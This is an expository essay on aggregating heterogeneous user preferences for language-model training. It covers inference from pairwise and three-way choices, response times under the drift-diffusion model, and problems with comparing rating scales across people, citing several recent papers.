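Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, either between two phrases or among three. The method repeatedly estimated how likely each user was to have each personality, then trained a separate language model for each personality on the choices, weighted by those probabilities.

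With choices among three, accuracy was 58 percent for both of the opposite personalities, compared with 52 and 55 percent with pairs. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better, at 65 percent against 63. Models trained on the users' true types reached 71 to 77 percent, so models still had much to learn about users after one choice among three. A choice among three also rules out two options instead of one, which may explain part of the improvement.

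In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove the result about two comparisons. They also treat utility as a weighted sum of features, so a list of weights, θ, describes each user. For a pair of responses, the list q is the first response's features minus the second's. In the basic version, a user picks the first response exactly when the weighted sum θ·q is positive, and the developer can find a pair whose q points in any chosen direction.

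Under these assumptions, one comparison per user is enough to find the average weights:

1. Ask each user about a q that points in a random direction.
2. Record q if she picks the first response, and zero if she picks the second.
3. Average the records over all users.

This works because, if the developer asked one user about every possible direction, the parts of q perpendicular to θ would cancel. The average would be a fixed multiple of θ (about 0.32 with two features). If every user's θ has the same length, the multiple is the same for everyone, so averaging over users gives that multiple of the average θ. The developer can then calculate every response's average utility.

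This is consistent with the earlier proof that pooled comparisons cannot always identify the output with the higher average utility. That proof allowed users' stakes to differ in any way, whereas Ge and colleagues give every user's weight vector θ a length of 1. A user with weights ten times as large would give the same answers. If features vary independently and equally across responses, fixing the length of θ also fixes the standard deviation of a user's utilities, so the assumption amounts to spread normalization.

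The average weights don't show how much users differ. They are zero whether users split evenly over length or over formality. With two comparisons from each user, the developer can learn how often particular weights occur together.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons from each user are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. One comparison per user determines the average of any product of an odd number of weights. Any product of an even number of weights can be split into two products that each have an odd number, and each of the user's two answers supplies one of them.

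One graded answer per user is also enough for almost any threshold. Suppose users say whether they strongly prefer the first response, and "strongly" means a gain of at least 0.5. If the two responses differ only in length, by one unit, half of the users who are split over length will say yes, but none of those split over formality will. This requires that the developer can control the size of the difference and that "strongly" means the same amount to everyone.

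Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, ask whether choices can reveal that people who like one output also tend to like another. They assume that the population's utilities follow a joint bell curve. If all outputs have the same average utility, users split evenly between any two, whatever the correlations, so pairwise choices can't reveal them. But if users choose among three such recipes and two are near-copies, the distinct one gets about 50 percent of the choices and each near-copy gets about 25 percent, whereas three unrelated recipes would get a third each. They prove that choices among three outputs determine all the averages and correlations, apart from an overall scale.

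### Where the shared unit comes from

None of these methods measures a unit shared across users, because Cara would give the same answers if her utilities and her errors were all ten times as large. Ge and colleagues set the unit by giving everyone weights of the same length, and Chidambaram and colleagues by giving everyone errors of the same size. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues rely on the assumption that users' utilities follow a bell curve. Multiplying each person's utilities by a different factor would leave every choice unchanged, but the utilities would generally no longer follow a bell curve.

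The methods can show how users trade one feature against another and how these trade-offs vary across the population. To use two comparisons, the developer must also know which answers came from the same person, but Ge and colleagues note that typical datasets don't keep annotators' identifiers.

### How long a choice takes

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of users who strongly want to skip a product and do so quickly. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), people use response speed to judge how much others care, for instance when bargaining.

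The drift-diffusion model, from cognitive psychology, explains the pattern. As a person compares X and Y, evidence builds up with random fluctuations. She chooses Y when the net evidence reaches a boundary, a, and X when it reaches −a. The evidence moves at an average rate v, called the drift, which is proportional to her gain from Y. The smaller her gain or loss, the longer the evidence takes to reach a boundary and the more likely it is to reach the wrong one.

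Score each choice of Y as +1 and each choice of X as −1, and measure drift on a scale where the random fluctuations have a standard size. If one user repeats a comparison many times, the model implies that

$$\frac{\text{average score}}{\text{average time}} = \frac{v}{a}$$

Suppose an indifferent user takes 10 seconds on average, and three other users have the same boundary:

| Gain from Y | Chance of choosing Y | Average time | Average score ÷ average time |
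|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 73% | 9.2 seconds | +0.05 |
| −6 | 0.2% | 3.3 seconds | −0.3 |
| −60 | almost 0% | 0.3 seconds | −3 |

The last two users make nearly identical choices, but their times differ by a factor of ten. The last column is proportional to the gains, so the developer can use response times to recover the sizes of the gains, which can't be read from choices alone. In practice, recorded times also include the time spent reading the two responses, which takes longer than 0.3 seconds. The developer has to estimate reading time and subtract it, so very large stakes remain hard to measure.

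Pooling different people's answers can also change the sign of the result. In the earlier split population, 82 percent gain 1 and 18 percent lose 6. The average of their individual score-to-time ratios is about −0.013, but dividing the pooled average score by the pooled average time gives about +0.024. The pooled figure gives more weight to people who take longer, who in this case are the people who gain.

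In the model, a different calculation avoids this by giving fast choices much more weight than slow ones. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can use response times to recover the population's average preference without knowing who gave each answer. Its method estimates the boundary from the same data, but assumes that everyone has the same boundary.

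Response times therefore give a scale for comparing one user's gains, provided that her boundary stays the same, but they don't give a unit shared across users. If Cara needs twice as much evidence as Ana before deciding, her ratio is half of Ana's for the same drift, so treating the ratios as a common unit would give less weight to cautious people. People may also differ in how much drift a given benefit produces.

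*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes response times as essentially free to collect, and proposes a training method in which small errors in the estimated timing model don't bias the reward. According to Echenique and colleagues, standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times. Developers who start recording them would have to work out whether a user chose quickly because of a strong preference, because the text was short, or because the user was in a hurry.

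### Relabelling the scale

With ratings, users themselves report how large the benefits are. Suppose two users each give X a 3 on a five-point scale, while one gives Y a 2 and the other gives it a 5. Y has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. Suppose 5 is then relabeled as 3.5 and 4 as 3.25. The order of the ratings and the users' opinions are the same, but Y's mean falls to 2.75, below X's.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, raise this problem for research that compares groups by their average happiness. People report happiness in ordered categories, such as "not too happy" and "very happy". Researchers often assume that a hidden happiness score follows a bell curve in each group and estimate its mean and spread from the share of people in each category. Bond and Lang show that unless the two spreads are exactly equal, a relabelling of the hidden scores can reverse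 which group has the higher mean.

For example, suppose the hidden scores for Y have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and those for X have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Replacing every score h with $e^h$ preserves their order. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of $e^h$ is $e^{m + s^2/2}$, so Y's average becomes about 2.0 and X's about 3.1. X overtakes Y because the new labels stretch the top of the scale, where X has more people. This reversal can happen even if everyone uses the scale in the same way.

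No relabelling could reverse the ranking of two groups if one had at least as large a share of people above every level, as with scores in a split test. But categories don't show how people are distributed within them, and Bond and Lang think the conditions for ranking groups without assuming a particular curve are unlikely ever to hold. They reject those conditions for nine prominent areas of happiness research.

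Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, acknowledge that wellbeing research is in trouble if suitable relabellings can reverse many of its results. *A Happy Probability* (2024) replies that we should ask how close ratings are to a cardinal scale, because small departures from one may make no practical difference. In the example with two users, Y keeps the higher mean as long as the two steps from 3 to 5 are together worth more than the single step from 2 to 3, so only a severe distortion of the scale would reverse the result.

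*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found only mild departures from even spacing in its experiments. It then replicated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers to see how departures of this size would change them. The direction of an effect was very robust, but the relative sizes of effects were unreliable.

This is reassuring for a developer who only wants to know whether Y's average rating is higher than X's, but less so for one deciding how much accuracy to give up for brevity, because that decision depends on relative sizes.

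Evenly spaced scale points would still not give users a common unit, which *The comparability of subjective scales* treats as a further requirement. In the example, Y gives one user one point less than X and the other user two points more, so X has the higher total benefit if the first user's points are worth more than twice the second's.

### Whether people use scales alike

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured how differently people use a scale from 0 to 100. They gave 3,358 online workers 18 calibration questions, each of which should have the same true answer for everyone. The workers judged visible features, such as how dark a circle was, and rated the well-being of people in short descriptions. If two people see the same circle and one answers 60 and the other 80, the difference probably comes from how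 they use the scale.

Apart from random errors, each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's. Two numbers can therefore describe how a person uses the scale:

$$\text{her rating} = \text{shift} + \text{stretch} \times \text{average respondent's rating}$$

Suppose the average respondent rates two circles 50 and 70, and Ana rates them 30 and 80. Her ratings are the average ratings multiplied by a stretch of 50/20, or 2.5, plus a shift of −95. If she uses the scale the same way for the assistant's responses, a gain of 20 points on her scale equals 8 of the average respondent's points. The shift cancels out of each gain, so the developer needs only the stretch to sum gains across users.

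Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in both numbers. When they surveyed people again, typically after seven weeks, nearly 90 percent of the variation in the stretch persisted, but only about half of the variation in the shift did. The stretch, which is the number that matters for a sum, is therefore more stable, and a developer might not have to measure it often.

The corrections barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and demographic characteristics, but they changed several results for anxiety. Together with a correction for random errors, they reduced the measured variance in well-being by more than half. They also brought people's ratings of their own height closer to their height in physical units, which is good evidence that the method removes real differences in scale use.

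Unlike normalization, calibration can preserve differences in what people have at stake. If Cara answers the calibration questions like everyone else but rates X at 90 and Y at 10, her gap remains 80 points. Benjamin and colleagues criticize standardizing each person's ratings because it doesn't distinguish differences in how people use the scale from true differences in their answers.

But calibration doesn't fully establish a common unit. Only about three fifths of the variation in how people used the scale was shared across different kinds of questions, so someone's ratings of circles are an imperfect guide to how she uses the scale to rate an assistant. With few calibration questions, corrections for individuals are noisy and biased, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and other statistics for the whole sample instead. Developers who want to sum benefits may need only the corrected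 average.

A deeper problem is that two people can't experience the same benefit from a response the way they can look at the same circle. The ends of the scale were "lowest level possible" and "highest level possible". If Cara's well-being can vary more than Ana's, these labels may describe a wider range for her, and asking about circles would not reveal it. To get a shared unit from calibration, we have to assume that people who describe circles the same way also describe equal benefits the same way.

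Datasets of AI ratings raise the same issue. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected feedback on language models from 1,500 people, including samples representative of the UK and the US. Participants received no guidelines about what makes a response good, so that their ratings would reflect their own views. Each rating links to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile, so a developer can see whether one person's ratings are usually lower than another's. The ratings alone do not show whether the person who gave lower ratings is a harsher judge or got less benefit from the responses.

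Adjusting for the profiles would solve only part of this problem, because Benjamin and colleagues found that differences in scale use within demographic groups were large compared with those between groups. A developer who collects similar data could ask every participant a few calibration questions, and ask some of them again weeks later to check whether their use of the scale has changed.
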